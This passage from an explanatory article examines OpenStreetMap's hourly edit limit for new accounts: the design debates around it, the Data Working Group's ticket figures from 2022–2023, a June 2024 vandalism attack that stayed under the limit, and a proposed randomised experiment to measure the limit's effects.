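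Harel M preferred to judge experience by the number of past edits instead of time. This would stop somebody from opening an account, making one edit and waiting for the limit to rise. Hughes (2023), in *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, had explained two days earlier that the database would have to read all of a user's changeset records to add up their edits, which takes a lot of computing resources. Edit counts also wouldn't help first-time volunteers at a mapathon, and somebody could raise their count by using a script to make harmless edits in bulk.

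Limiting new accounts by IP address could block a classroom. Thirty pupils in a classroom typically share one address, so they could look like one attacker with thirty accounts.

A limit can damage the map if it takes effect halfway through an upload. In August 2025, a mapper with a new account tried to upload about 1,100 objects from JOSM, which split them into two requests. The first request went through, but the second failed with a message about the limit. The map was left with only part of the change, and the buildings ended up scrambled. Woazboat (2025), in *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, presumed that the server had blocked some of the node movements.

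Raifer (2023), in *Report rate limit settings in capabilities API call*, argued that an error at upload comes too late to handle the problem gracefully. He wanted editing programs to receive the limit in advance so that they could warn people. The programs could estimate the limit well enough for any user who had no reports or blocks against them. A warning would help honest newcomers without allowing vandals any more edits. It would also show vandals the limit, but the limit is already public.

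Grinberger and Minghini think the project is more resilient because a few local mappers and members of the Data Working Group could organise quickly in an emergency. But they also see a risk, because this small group changed the rules for contributors worldwide without general agreement. If this happened often, the project's procedures could become less stable. *What happens when VGI is threatened?* (2025), a paper with the same title, describes a conflict between reducing vulnerability and enhancing openness. OpenStreetMap depends on the assumption that contributors mean well, which is usually right.

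### Did mass vandalism fall?

The Data Working Group's workload gives only a poor indication. The table combines its two reports from the second half of 2023 with the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q3 2022* and *DWG Activity Report Q2 2023*.

| Period | New tickets | Median time to first reply | Active members |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 579 | 6 hours | 13 |
| April–June 2023 | 573 | 9 hours | 12 |
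| July–September 2023 | 1,151 | 6 hours | 13 |
| October–December 2023 | 818 | 9 hours | 11 |

The number of tickets doubled during the attacks on Russian names and fell by 29% in the next quarter, even though that quarter included the attack on Israel. Ticket counts therefore don't measure damage well. One ticket may concern a footpath across somebody's garden and another the data for a whole city. The limit was also in force for only part of the last quarter. Reply times show how quickly the group first answered, not how long repairs took.

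The Data Working Group says that restrictions on creating accounts and the limit on new accounts eventually dealt with the attacks on Russian names. Its members saw the attacks first-hand, so their judgement carries some weight. But the group doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and the vandals might have lost interest anyway. The Foundation doesn't seem to have published comparable workload figures for 2025 or 2026.

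Mass vandalism continued after the limit was introduced. On 12 June 2024, vandals registered at least 24 accounts, apparently by hand. In about an hour the next morning, they uploaded 17,763 versions of objects, or about 740 per account. That is below the limit of 1,000 and far below what one account had done in October 2023. The attackers may have been keeping under the limit or may have just worked more slowly.

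The first attack that June lasted 1 hour and 39 minutes, and the clean-up took another 3 hours and 14 minutes. It took that long partly because fifteen otherwise uninvolved people tried to help and often restored versions made by other vandals. The Data Working Group dealt with later rounds faster, often in less than an hour, whereas repairs in 2023 had taken weeks. The smaller number of edits, the better scripts and the group's experience must all have helped, but comparing these two attacks can't show how much each contributed.

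Researchers would need a group of similar accounts without the limit to separate these effects. OpenStreetMap could randomly assign new accounts a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 edits an hour, then count how many honest newcomers in each group were still mapping six months later. This would test the organisers' fear that blocked volunteers don't return. The experiment would be less reliable for vandalism, because an attacker with several accounts would probably have some in each group and could switch to those with the higher limit. The accounts with the lower limit would then look safer even if the total damage hadn't changed.
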